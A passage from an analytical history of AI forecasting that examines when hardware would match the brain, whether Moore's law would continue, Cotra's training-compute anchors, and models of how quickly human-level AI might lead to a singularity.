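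One weakness is that employing someone costs far more than $1,000, so businesses would presumably buy such machines well before the price fell that low. Moravec's own account of robot learning also makes an expensive first machine look more worthwhile than he allowed. He expected manufacturers to train programs on large computers, perhaps supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor, and copy the results into any number of robots. If developers can copy an artificial person in the same way, a $20 million computer that produces one has produced the software for all the later ones. Each copy would still need brain-scale hardware, so Moravec's price matters more for when human-level AI becomes common than for when it first exists.

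Eder replaced Moravec's $1,000 with an estimate of what the work is worth. In his January 2003 message, he valued a computer that could do a design engineer's work around the clock at about $3 million. Such a machine would work 168 hours a week, roughly four times as long as an engineer on a 40-hour week. Eder put the brain at between 100 and 100,000 teraflops, where one teraflop is 10¹² FLOP/s, so his range for the brain is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷. Dividing $3 million by these figures gives the price at which the machine becomes worth buying:

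- $30,000 per teraflop, if the brain needs 100 teraflops.
- $30 per teraflop, if it needs 100,000.

He thought these prices were 5 and 20 years away, in 2008 and 2023. Adding his seven years for deployment gives 2015 and 2030, the two ends of his range. The prices differ by a factor of a thousand over fifteen years, so he was in effect assuming a doubling time of 18 months. His figures also imply that a teraflop cost about $300,000 in early 2003.

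A computer with the brain's computing power reaches a price of $3 million about eleven and a half doublings before it reaches $1,000. With a doubling time of 18 months, that is 17 years earlier. Adding Eder's seven years reduces the gap to ten. His threshold seems more sensible because it depends on what a buyer would gain. But it assumes that a computer with enough operations per second can already do an engineer's job, so the software has to be written before the crossover or in the seven years after it.

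Seven years may also be too short for deployment. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More, the co-founder of the Extropy Institute, accepted that computers would probably have as much raw power as the brain by around 2030. But he complained that such projections often ignored economics, politics and culture. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s, when companies had reorganized to make better use of them. He estimated that the singularity would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century.

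Kurzweil replied that two world wars and the Cold War hadn't made "the slightest dent" in the underlying trends, and that even the Great Depression caused only a slight deviation. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that politics or a recession might stop computers from getting cheaper, but it doesn't address More's example, in which computers got cheaper on schedule and companies still took decades to benefit.

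### Kurzweil's shrinking doubling time

Most forecasters used a constant doubling time. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and his line curved upward. He estimated that speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moravec saw a similar pattern in his own data, with the doubling time falling from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

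Kurzweil explained the curve with a simple model in which computing power is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, since engineers use computers to design better ones. This feedback produces ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil then added that spending on computers also grows exponentially, so that knowledge increases in proportion to the total amount of computing people buy. The growth rate then rises with spending, which produces what he calls double exponential growth.

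The algebra in his essay has a slip. His final expression simplifies to a constant raised to the power of time squared, which grows faster than an ordinary exponential but more slowly than a double one. The assumptions do lead to a double exponential if one solves the equations correctly, and the formula he fitted to the historical data has the right form:

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11

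In this formula, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2050.

The shrinking doubling time makes little difference to the date of hardware parity. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for one brain, in about 2028, four years later than with the shrinking. Later dates change much more. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of ten billion brains around 2049, but with a constant doubling time that would take until about 2068. People who doubted the acceleration could therefore accept roughly his date for hardware parity and still have good reason to reject his date for the singularity.

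One reason to doubt the acceleration is that it depends on spending. Bostrom noted that the industry was spending $20 billion to $30 billion a year on microchip research and development, and that this funding would level off "sooner or later". In Kurzweil's model, the doubling time becomes constant again when total spending on computers stops growing. Bostrom also described the doubling time for chips as fluctuating, which supports the acceleration less than a steady decline would. However, his history starts in 1965 and mostly covers circuit density, so he and Kurzweil were measuring different things.

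*The Law of Accelerating Returns* gives two different years for when $1,000 will buy the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil's list of dates from his formula has "around the year 2023", but he writes in a later paragraph that personal computers will get there by around 2020. Both years were there from the start, since they appear in a full copy that J. R. Molloy sent to a mailing list in February 2001 in case the essay disappeared from the internet.

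The calculated date is 2023, because Kurzweil's formula reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ late in that year. For 2020 it gives only about 6% of that figure. The year 2020 seems to be a round number he liked to use. It appears in a talk printed by Partisan Review (2000), where he added that he might be off by a couple of years. He used it again in July 2001, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*.

Enthusiasts took the acceleration as a reason to expect parity even sooner. In *Singularity FAQ for Dummies*, Bats (2005) recounts that extrapolations had moved from 2035 to 2030 and then to 2020 as people noticed that computers were improving faster than exponentially. He expected further revisions in the same direction and thought the hardware would probably arrive before 2020. His date was also earlier because he used a lower estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplies neurons, connections and firing rates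 to get Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶, then adopts 10¹⁴ as more accurate, which reduces the growth required by more than seven doublings.

### Would chips keep getting better?

All of these dates depend on computing power continuing to grow, and people in the industry regularly gave reasons why it wouldn't. According to Moravec, a wave of articles argued this in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Engineers also warned that chips would soon produce too much heat, and that stray radiation was making the smaller memory cells lose their contents.

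Instead, progress sped up. Manufacturers switched to light with a shorter wavelength, reduced voltages, and found better insulators and non-radioactive packaging. Moravec says many of these solutions had been in research laboratories for years, but the engineers busy perfecting existing processes had barely noticed them. He concludes that "there is a way" where there is enough money to be made.

In 1996 another wave of articles suggested that progress might end within about a decade. Details on chips were nearing 0.1 micrometres, and electrons would soon leak out of transistors by quantum tunnelling, which lets a particle cross a barrier that should stop it. A new factory cost close to a billion dollars. Moravec answered that cheaper factories could make the same chips in smaller quantities and at a higher price. This answer fits poorly with his forecast, which depended on the price of computing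 continuing to fall.

Moravec's answer on tunnelling was better. Researchers were developing components that exploit the wave behaviour of electrons and work better as they get smaller. They had mostly demonstrated these at a few degrees above absolute zero, but Moravec expected them to work at room temperature once engineers had shrunk them to about 0.01 micrometres. His deadline of 2030 also left room for a slowdown. He thought existing techniques would produce chips of more than 100,000 MIPS within another decade, which would still need to become a thousand times faster. Doubling every year from 2008 would achieve that by 2018, and doubling every two years, the old pace, would achieve it by 2028.

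In October 1997 Finney predicted on the Extropians list that there would be "a big wall in computer technology" within ten years. He doubted that performance for the price would double even five more times in that period, which is the slowest rate in the table above. Yudkowsky replied "Yawn" and listed copper circuits, quantum transistors, nanotechnology and several other remedies. Finney answered that some had nothing to do with the limits of silicon, and that most of the rest were unlikely to yield commercial components in time. He also recalled that in 1961 G. Harry Stine had extrapolated how fast people could travel and found that their speed would become infinite in 1982.

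The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) raised a more general objection in *Postscript Re*, asking whether Kurzweil was choosing points that fitted the curve he wanted. Someone could equally plot Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and the recent failures of Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Lanier accepted that exponential trends exist but thought they tend to run into limits. As an illustration, he imagined a "Kurzweilosaurus" that saw dinosaurs competing to be bigger and predicted that their descendants would soon touch the moon.

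Kurzweil replied to Lanier's objection about the data in *One Half an Argument*. He said that adding more machines only made the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier thought any calculator of 1901 offered better value than a computer of 2001. This is a strong answer for computing, where speed per dollar is a fairly objective measure. It works less well for the broader history of evolution and invention, where somebody has to decide which events count as milestones.

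Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that chips had limits, and in his essay he predicted that Moore's law in the strict sense would end no later than 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. But he argued that each computing technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, before levelling off, and that the pressure to find a replacement increases as a technology approaches its limit. Engineers had already made four such replacements in the twentieth century, moving from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the next technology to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, and in 2001 he reported that several projects had small working systems.

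Four successful replacements are decent evidence that engineers would find a fifth, but weaker evidence that it would arrive on time. A ten-year gap between flat chips and their successor would hardly show on a graph covering a century, yet it would delay a $1,000 computer with the brain's computing power from 2023 to the 2030s.

Bostrom was more cautious than Moravec or Kurzweil. He thought existing silicon technology would reach its physical limit in about 2007, and he listed possible ways around this, including extreme ultraviolet light, stacked layers and new materials such as gallium arsenide. But he didn't think Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years. He wrote that computing power might well keep doubling after 2012, but that the past trend couldn't show that it would. Forecasters would instead have to consider what was physically possible, which wouldn't tell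 them when anyone would build it.

Only three of the twelve dates in the table, 2004, 2007 and 2010, come before 2012. All three assume a supercomputer and the lower brain estimate. Bostrom's own dates for 10¹⁷ ops, 2015 and 2024, fall outside the period for which he trusted the trend, and so do all the dates for a personal computer.

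## From fast enough hardware to human-level software

The formula gives the year when a computer could do as many operations per second as a brain, but that computer would still need a program. In October 2005 Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. He added that there seemed to have been no recent dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

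The less closely a program copies individual neurons, the less computation it needs, but the harder it is to write. The essay *ripples and puddles* describes the extreme case, a program with human intelligence that might run on an ordinary PC of the time but might take geniuses several lifetimes to write.

### AI on slow computers

Moravec expected programs to improve as researchers got faster computers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he called human performance in most areas "as elusive as ever", although AI researchers had put in thousands of person-years over the previous decade.

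His 1998 paper attributed this to the limited power of the computers used for AI. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect. Computers got cheaper, but AI researchers had less and less to spend on each one. In the 1950s the few AI laboratories used the largest machines of the day. In the 1970s most used PDP-10s, which provided just under 1 MIPS, and the $10,000 workstations of the mid-1980s provided about the same.

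After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and Moravec thought programs improved as a result. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at 10 MIPS, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples at 100 MIPS. In 1992 a program called Sphinx II, trained on hundreds of hours of volunteers' speech, recognized several thousand words from any English speaker. In 1996 a theorem prover ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

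Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec had picked favourable fields. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they thought computing power was the limit there, and had worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers would not necessarily help with those problems.

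Moravec answered that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only conscious thought. He argued that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked why that knowledge should accumulate at the same pace as hardware improved. Moravec hoped that a commercial robot industry would soon start gathering the data. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers enormous computers overnight, but thought that computing power determined the rate of progress for the time being.

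He then wrote down a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS, and computing power per dollar doubles every year. The computers have to become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings, so AI arrives in year 20. If the funders fire half the researchers and spend the money on computers for the rest, it could arrive in year 19, and if they keep only ten people, in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make enough discoveries by then, because discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

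The model assumes that the software will be ready when the hardware is, so it can't be evidence for that. Moravec's history is good evidence that slow computers held some kinds of AI back. It is weaker evidence that fast ones would be enough, and Moravec concedes in his remark about lottery tickets that the number of people working on the problem matters too.

In the same exchange, Dan Clemmensen, who expected a singularity by 2006, guessed that reprogrammable chips could already match Deep Blue's computing power at an affordable price without being limited to chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI was available and the rest was "merely" a small matter of programming.

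### Learning from the brain

Bostrom doubted that people could program a mind by hand. A team had spent more than a decade typing facts and rules of thumb into a program called CYC, and he didn't think this approach would convince a sceptic. He proposed that a machine learn as a child does. It would need cameras, microphones and perhaps robot limbs, which already existed, as well as a suitable initial network and learning rules.

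Bostrom didn't think the usual learning rule, backpropagation, would be enough. It works backwards through a network, adjusting each connection to reduce the error in the output. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time tended to rise dramatically with size. It also needed more detailed feedback than the real world usually provides. He thought the brain might use only two or three learning rules. One could be Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and another could depend on rewards.

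The initial network worried him more. If each human ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, neuroscientists would have to work out an enormous number of circuits. But experiments suggested that the cortex was flexible. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille. Moravec made the related argument that the human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one.

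These findings supported Bostrom's guess that neuroscientists might learn enough by 2012, but they did little to establish the year, because a short set of instructions can still be very hard to discover. Bostrom was right that learning would matter more than hand-written rules, but he expected the learning method to come from neuroscience. Developers instead built today's large neural networks without first finding the brain's learning rules, and they train them with backpropagation, which he thought would scale badly.

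Kurzweil hoped to take the design from the brain. In his 2001 essay he suggested scanning a frozen brain in thin slices, and he expected that by about 2030 microscopic robots in the blood vessels could scan a living one. Researchers had already modelled parts of the systems that process sight and sound. He thought they could copy other regions in the same way, without first needing a general theory of intelligence.

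This approach doesn't require a brilliant programmer, but it does require a scanner, and the falling price of computing can't be used to predict when someone will build one. A close copy of a brain would also need far more computing power than the efficient program Moravec had in mind. Kurzweil's date for the hardware therefore can't be taken as the date for the scanned brain that was supposed to run on it.

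### Late software and blind search

Vinge expected the software to come only after hardware matched the brain's computing power, but he didn't estimate how long after. If researchers needed a thousand times that much power, they would have to wait another 10 to 20 years. He also imagined that the breakthrough would surprise its makers, who would protest that their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

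Vinge saw that parity isn't necessary either. Someone with the right program could run it on a weaker computer and accept an artificial person who thought slowly. With a hundredth of the brain's computing power, a day's thought would take a little over three months. He called this far-fetched. He thought improving people with computers was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, because the hardest design problems are already solved in the human brain.

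The brute-force search that Worley proposed as a last resort, and expected to be possible by 2040, required no understanding. Trying every possible program is infeasible, because there are 2^1,000 programs of just 1,000 bits, a number with more than 300 digits. A genetic algorithm does better because it builds on programs that have already done well, as evolution does, but evolution's search was long. In the exchange with Hanson, Moravec estimated that it took no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including all the failures.

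If each experiment takes a day on a computer running at Moravec's 10¹⁴ ops, it needs about 10¹⁹ operations, and all the experiments together need about 10³⁷. If the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled every 12 months from 1997, the fastest one at the end of 2039 would do about 7 × 10²⁴ ops and would need nearly 50,000 years for the search. The search could take far less computation, because many of evolution's experiments involved animals with tiny brains and Moravec thought engineers had already repeated much of its work. But Worley's date of 2040 requires tens of thousands of times less computation, and he gave no reason to expect that.

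### Missing ideas and bloated programs

John McCarthy thought computers were already fast enough. According to his student Moravec, McCarthy wrote in many essays that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly estimated at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In slides for a talk, McCarthy said that computers a thousand times faster, more facts in CYC, or bigger neural nets would not lead to human-level AI. He wanted programs that could reason about the reality behind appearances, and he thought hundreds of research groups were limiting themselves with old ideas from behaviourism and positivism.

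His answer about neural nets looks much weaker now, because much of the later progress in AI came from running bigger networks on computers many thousands of times faster. He was partly right about the need for new ideas, since researchers also had to invent better network designs and training methods. His objection to using the growth of hardware to predict when AI will arrive still holds.

In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier describes a "reverse Moore's Law" for software in general, under which programs grow slower and more bloated until they use up any improvement in the hardware. A decade earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster and had far more storage, but indexing took all night. He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from superintelligent robots.

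Lanier's explanation is partly mathematical, because many problems take more than twice as long to solve when they double in size. If doubling the size of a problem quadruples the time, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem only about 32 times as large. Programs also accumulate old code that no longer fits together, and programmers in a hurry leave it for their successors to fix. Lanier saw no evidence that hardware was improving fast enough under Moore's law to overcome these problems without new intellectual achievements.

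Kurzweil replied in his 2005 book that software also improves at an accelerating rate, but with a longer doubling time than hardware. The web page *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints his reply. Lanier had already conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved. In Edge's *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, his worst examples were systems like Windows, which he distinguished by their complicated interfaces to their surroundings. That distinction weakens his argument against AI, because a neural network repeats a few simple operations an enormous number of times and so can grow without accumulating nearly as much incompatible code. His mathematical point applies to neural networks more directly. If a network ten times as large also needs ten times as many examples, training it takes about a hundred times as many operations.

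### How a hardware date became an AI date

People retelling a forecast can easily turn a date for hardware into a date for AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) criticized Moravec for predicting human-level AI in about 2010 in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In the comments, Yudkowsky added that Moravec might have updated the argument by 1998, after ten more years had made the 2010 date look less likely. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that this was uncharitable and probably a misreading. He quoted Moravec's prediction that, if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would provide "the 10 teraops required for a humanlike computer" before 2010, and a $1,000 machine would do so by 2030.

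That sentence is a forecast of hardware, since it is about when the operations will be available. But the phrase "humanlike computer" is unfortunate, because anyone who remembers only that and the year will remember a prediction of AI. Christiano's impression was that Moravec expected AI to transform the world sometime between about 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error.

*Mind Children* does forecast AI, but for a later date. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book opens with Moravec's belief that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. Another participant in the 2021 discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, passed on a claim that the book predicted human-level machines by 2028. He then skimmed the book and concluded that this forty-year forecast was for computing power in a personal computer, but he also found a passage that seemed to say machines would surpass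 people in every important way within fifty years.

Moravec updated his argument between 1988 and 1998, as Yudkowsky had suggested, but mostly by changing the hardware estimate. By his own account, he raised the brain's requirement from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ ops when he started scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Computing prices had also started to fall faster, so his date for a cheap machine stayed at about 2030. In 2004 he recalled having predicted a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, but his 1988 book predicted a $1,000 one by 2030.

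Other retellings vary more. A reader's note on LibraryThing's *Mind Children* page gives around 2020 as the date when machine intelligence overtakes people. AGIRecord's *moravec-1988* page lists 2010 as Moravec's predicted date for AI and marks the prediction as wrong, but notes that he had extrapolated from hardware alone. His later writing distinguishes more clearly between the arrival of the hardware and the arrival of human-level AI. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American in 1999, he expected a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities by 2040, at least a decade after the cheap hardware. The article's opening summary says robot brains will start to rival human intelligence by 2050, so readers could take either year as his prediction.

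### The computation needed to learn

The forecasts around 2002 mostly compared rates, the operations per second of a brain and of a computer. A system that learns also needs training computation, the total number of operations used to teach it its abilities. A person's brain has been running for about 30 years by the time they are an experienced engineer. If it does 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is

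10¹⁵ × 30 × 365 × 24 × 60 × 60 ≈ 10²⁴ operations.

A computer running at exactly 10¹⁵ operations per second needs 30 years to do about 10²⁴ operations. If a computer had matched the brain's speed in 2004 and learned like a person, it would have been ready in 2034. If its makers had made a mistake in the initial network, they might not have noticed for years, and would then have had to start again.

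More hardware can shorten the wait. To finish in three months, the developers need 120 times the brain's computing power, or about seven doublings. Waiting for a single machine that fast adds 7 years if computing power doubles every 12 months and 14 years if it doubles every 24 months. They could instead buy 120 machines at once that each match the brain's computing power, if the learning can be divided among them.

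Moravec had partly allowed for this. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor, that would get through 30 years of learning in 11 days. Bostrom also pointed out that one machine could copy what another had learned.

The larger problem is that 10²⁴ operations are enough only if a machine learns as efficiently as a person. A child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If programmers don't know how to build in the same advantages, the machine may need much more training.

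### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, centred a 2020 draft report on training computation. She wanted to know when people could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the training computation with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The last column of the table, calculated by division, shows how long the training would take on a million processors that each do 10¹⁵ ops.

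| Anchor | What it is based on | Operations | Time on a million processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what one brain does while a person grows up | about 10²⁴ | 17 minutes |
| Neural network | training a network of roughly the brain's size | about 10³³ | 30,000 years |
| Genome | training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | about 10³³ | 30,000 years |
| Evolution | what all animals' nervous systems did since neurons appeared | about 10⁴¹ | 3 trillion years |

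The lifetime figure doesn't include any allowance for machines learning less efficiently than people. The neural-network figure is a billion times larger because it is based on how much data artificial networks need. Larger networks need more examples, and each example takes more computation if the network has to act for a long time before anyone can tell whether it did well. An example with feedback after an hour takes 3,600 times as much computation as one with feedback after a second. Cotra used a range of feedback times, so 10³³ is only the rough middle of a very wide spread.

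The wiki page *Hans Moravec* compares this estimate with the one in *Mind Children*. Moravec thought the finished program would run at 10¹³ operations per second, and Cotra thought about 10¹⁶. Those rates differ by only a factor of a thousand, but Cotra also included about 10³³ operations for training. Completing the training in a year would take a computer running at 3 × 10²⁵ operations per second, about three billion times the rate needed to run the finished program. Having to wait for a single machine that fast would delay the date by 32 years if computer speed doubled every 12 months, or by 63 years if it doubled every 24.

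Cotra gave most of the weight to the neural-network anchors. She also assumed that algorithms would improve, that computing would get cheaper and that developers would spend much more on training. From these she got a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. Two years later she moved her median to about 2040.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

By 2021 Yudkowsky thought that forecasts of this kind could not work, although he had based his own 1996 date on hardware growth. He agreed that Moravec had left out training, but thought the deeper mistake was to assume that a machine would need as much computation as a brain. According to the same wiki page, he compared this with the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but that doesn't mean human-level AI will also use 20 watts, or that it will arrive when engineers can supply them. Because computers and brains use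 operations differently, he saw no better reason to expect their operation counts to match than their power use.

The comparison is unfair in one way, because engineers could supply 20 watts long before they had computers, while computing power has limited what AI programs can do. But it exposes a gap in the argument. Cotra's 10³³ assumes that people would train a brain-sized network with roughly the methods of 2020, and a better method could need far less computation. Yudkowsky's objection therefore doesn't imply that AI will come late.

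Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, defended the use of computing power in forecasts. He pointed out that the computation available to AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI and its software had grown by only a few. More computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms by letting them run more experiments. He thought forecasters should consider computation, labour and time, but pay most attention to whichever was changing the most.

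Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, found this hard to reconcile with some obvious cases. She asked whether any amount of hardware would let an old chatbot like Eliza compete with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm improves with more computation only up to a point, and that new algorithms matter largely because they can use more of it. On this view, hardware and software progress together, roughly as Moravec had thought. Kosoy saw no reason for the relation between computation and performance to stay smooth when researchers switch to a very different kind of algorithm.

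Christiano tried to separate the contributions of hardware and software using chess, where old programs still run and players have numerical ratings. He compared the program that won the 1995 world computer championship with a modern one. Someone using the modern program could have won in 1995 on about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computation, while modern hardware would have reduced the cost to less than a thousandth. By that measure hardware had contributed much more. But software looks far more important if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015, because the old program can't reach that level on any realistic amount of hardware.

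Both answers are correct, and the second is closer to the situation of someone forecasting AI. AI researchers in 2002 wanted to reach a level of performance that no program had reached, rather than match an existing level with less computing power. They couldn't know whether more computing power would ever get their programs there.

Training runs since 2020 partly test Cotra's anchors. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, a third of the lifetime figure. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. GPT-4's training used about twenty times the lifetime figure, but the model still couldn't do everything an adult can, so the unadjusted figure was too low for the methods of 2023.

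The neural-network figure of 10³³ operations, by contrast, seems too high. It is two million times the computation used to train Grok 4. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two or three years, which would reduce it only four- to eightfold from 2020 to 2026. But AI systems in 2026 already do a good deal of skilled intellectual work, so that work, at least, seems to need far less training than 10³³ operations.

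## From human-level AI to a singularity

Forecasters expected human-level AI to lead to a singularity because intelligent machines could take over the research that makes machines better, as Good had suggested. Their guesses about how long the transition would take ranged from an hour to centuries.

| Writer | Year of statement | From what to what | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | first superhuman intelligence to a "Post-Human era" | days or months |
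| Yudkowsky | 1996 | brain-speed computers to unlimited speed | 4 years |
| Bostrom | 1997 | human-level AI to superintelligence | short, but no figure |
| Yudkowsky | 1998 | AI somewhat beyond human level to the singularity | an hour to a year |
| More | 1998 | human-level AI to enormously greater intelligence | years, decades or even centuries |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | human-level AI in 2029 to the singularity in 2045 | 16 years |

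Some of the disagreement comes from the different end points. Eder's seven years, unlike the other figures, are the time businesses would need to put the machines to use.

### Yudkowsky's doubling series

The four-year figure comes from *Staring Into the Singularity*, an essay that Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, recommended to "all humans on the planet Earth" when he announced it that November. Suppose computer speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once computers as fast as brains take over, they need two years for the next doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the same two years of work takes them one year, and the doubling after that takes six months:

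2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each term is half the one before, so the total approaches four years without passing it. An infinite number of doublings fits into those four years, and computer speed becomes infinite at the end.

The date attached to the series changed between versions. In the text that Hanson quoted in September 1998, computers reach human equivalence around 2035, which puts infinite speed in 2039. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted a later wording with the year 2021, perhaps from the May 2001 revision, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*. So 2021 may not have been in the 1996 essay. 2021 also seems to be the year when computers match the brain's processing power, in which case the series would end in 2025. Yudkowsky added that he would like to do it sooner.

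The series fails as a forecast long before it reaches infinity. For the 41st doubling, somebody would have to design, manufacture and switch on a faster chip in about 57 microseconds.

Faster thinking shortens only the part of the work that consists of thinking. Suppose a fraction f of each cycle goes on things that no amount of thought can hurry, such as running experiments or making chips. If the first doubling takes D years and we count it as number 0, then

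time for doubling n = D × [(1 − f) ÷ 2ⁿ + f].

With D = 2 and f = 0.1, the first four doublings take 24, 13, 8 and 5 months. After that the times level off at 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Every further doubling adds at least ten weeks, so the sum no longer converges and speed never becomes infinite. People living through this growth might still not care much that it was finite, because computers would become a thousand times faster in 5.6 years instead of 20, and about four billion times faster in ten.

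The result depends heavily on f, which nobody had measured. If half of each cycle can't be sped up, the doubling time settles at one year, and the improvement over ten years is 256-fold, compared with 32-fold without any help from AI.

Yudkowsky's series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Hanson doubted this in 1998. He pointed out that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, and explained that "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder". If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the series adds up to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much, the machines' growing speed only offsets the growing difficulty, and every doubling takes two years, as before. If the work grows faster than that, progress slows.

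Kurzweil and Moravec would have disputed Hanson's history, since both thought the doubling time had shrunk. But even their figures imply a much weaker feedback than the series needs. The doubling time had halved about once in the 32 or so doublings since the Second World War, whereas the series requires it to halve with every doubling. The comparison is a little unfair, because people were still doing most of the thinking, and the series starts only when computers do all of it.

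When Hanson attacked the series, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that it "does not describe a plausible situation". One of his reasons was that nothing justified continuing the doubling forever. He also wrote that the series left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and the possibility that machines would become more intelligent as well as faster. Yudkowsky later described everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete".

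### Faster hardware and copied skills

Bostrom's 1997 paper mentions that AIs would help to build better AIs, but it also gives two simpler reasons to expect a short gap. So his case doesn't depend on runaway self-improvement.

One reason is that hardware would keep improving. If processor speed doubles every 18 months, a human-level program will run eight times as fast after four and a half years, with no changes to its code. After fifteen years it will run about a thousand times as fast, enough to do a year's thinking in under nine hours. The other reason is that machines can copy skills. Every new surgeon has to train for years, but once one AI has mastered a field, its owners can load what it has learned into other machines.

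Neither argument leads to infinite speed or depends on machines making discoveries about AI. Their weakness is that a faster mind isn't necessarily a better one. Vinge made this point himself in 1993, when he doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at human insights. Copying helps more, since a machine with an expert's skill in every field would already outdo any single person, though not necessarily a good team of experts.

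### Kurzweil's 2045

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, dates the singularity by counting how much computation machines will do. He puts one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and rounds the number of people up to ten billion, so all human brains together do 10²⁶. He expects $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s, when the world will be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computers:

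(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second.

Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 because he expected the computers made that year to have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. He thought this would transform human capability profoundly enough to deserve the name.

He expected human-level AI in 2029, sixteen years before the singularity. Most of that gap comes from the factor of a billion. By his figures, in the early 2030s the computers made in one year would match the computing power of all human brains, but he wrote that this would not be the singularity because it would not yet expand intelligence profoundly. If computers match humanity in 2032, catching up takes about three of the sixteen years, and getting a billion times ahead takes the other thirteen.

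Kurzweil's date depends on the factor he chose. Growing a billionfold in 13 years means growing a thousandfold about every four and a third years. If he had required a thousand times humanity's computing power, the date would have been about 2036. A million times would have given about 2041, and a trillion times about 2049. Vinge's definition requires only the first superhuman intelligence, so under it Kurzweil's forecast puts the singularity in 2029 or soon after.

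The calculation of 2045 includes no step in which AI improves AI. It uses a budget and Kurzweil's price curve, in which the doubling time shrinks. Objections about runaway loops therefore don't apply to it, but 2045 is only a hardware date. A billion times as much computation is not obviously a billion times as much intelligence. Moravec thought that much more searching makes a chess program moderately stronger, and if intelligence follows the same pattern, the gain could be far smaller.

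### The 1998 dispute about timing

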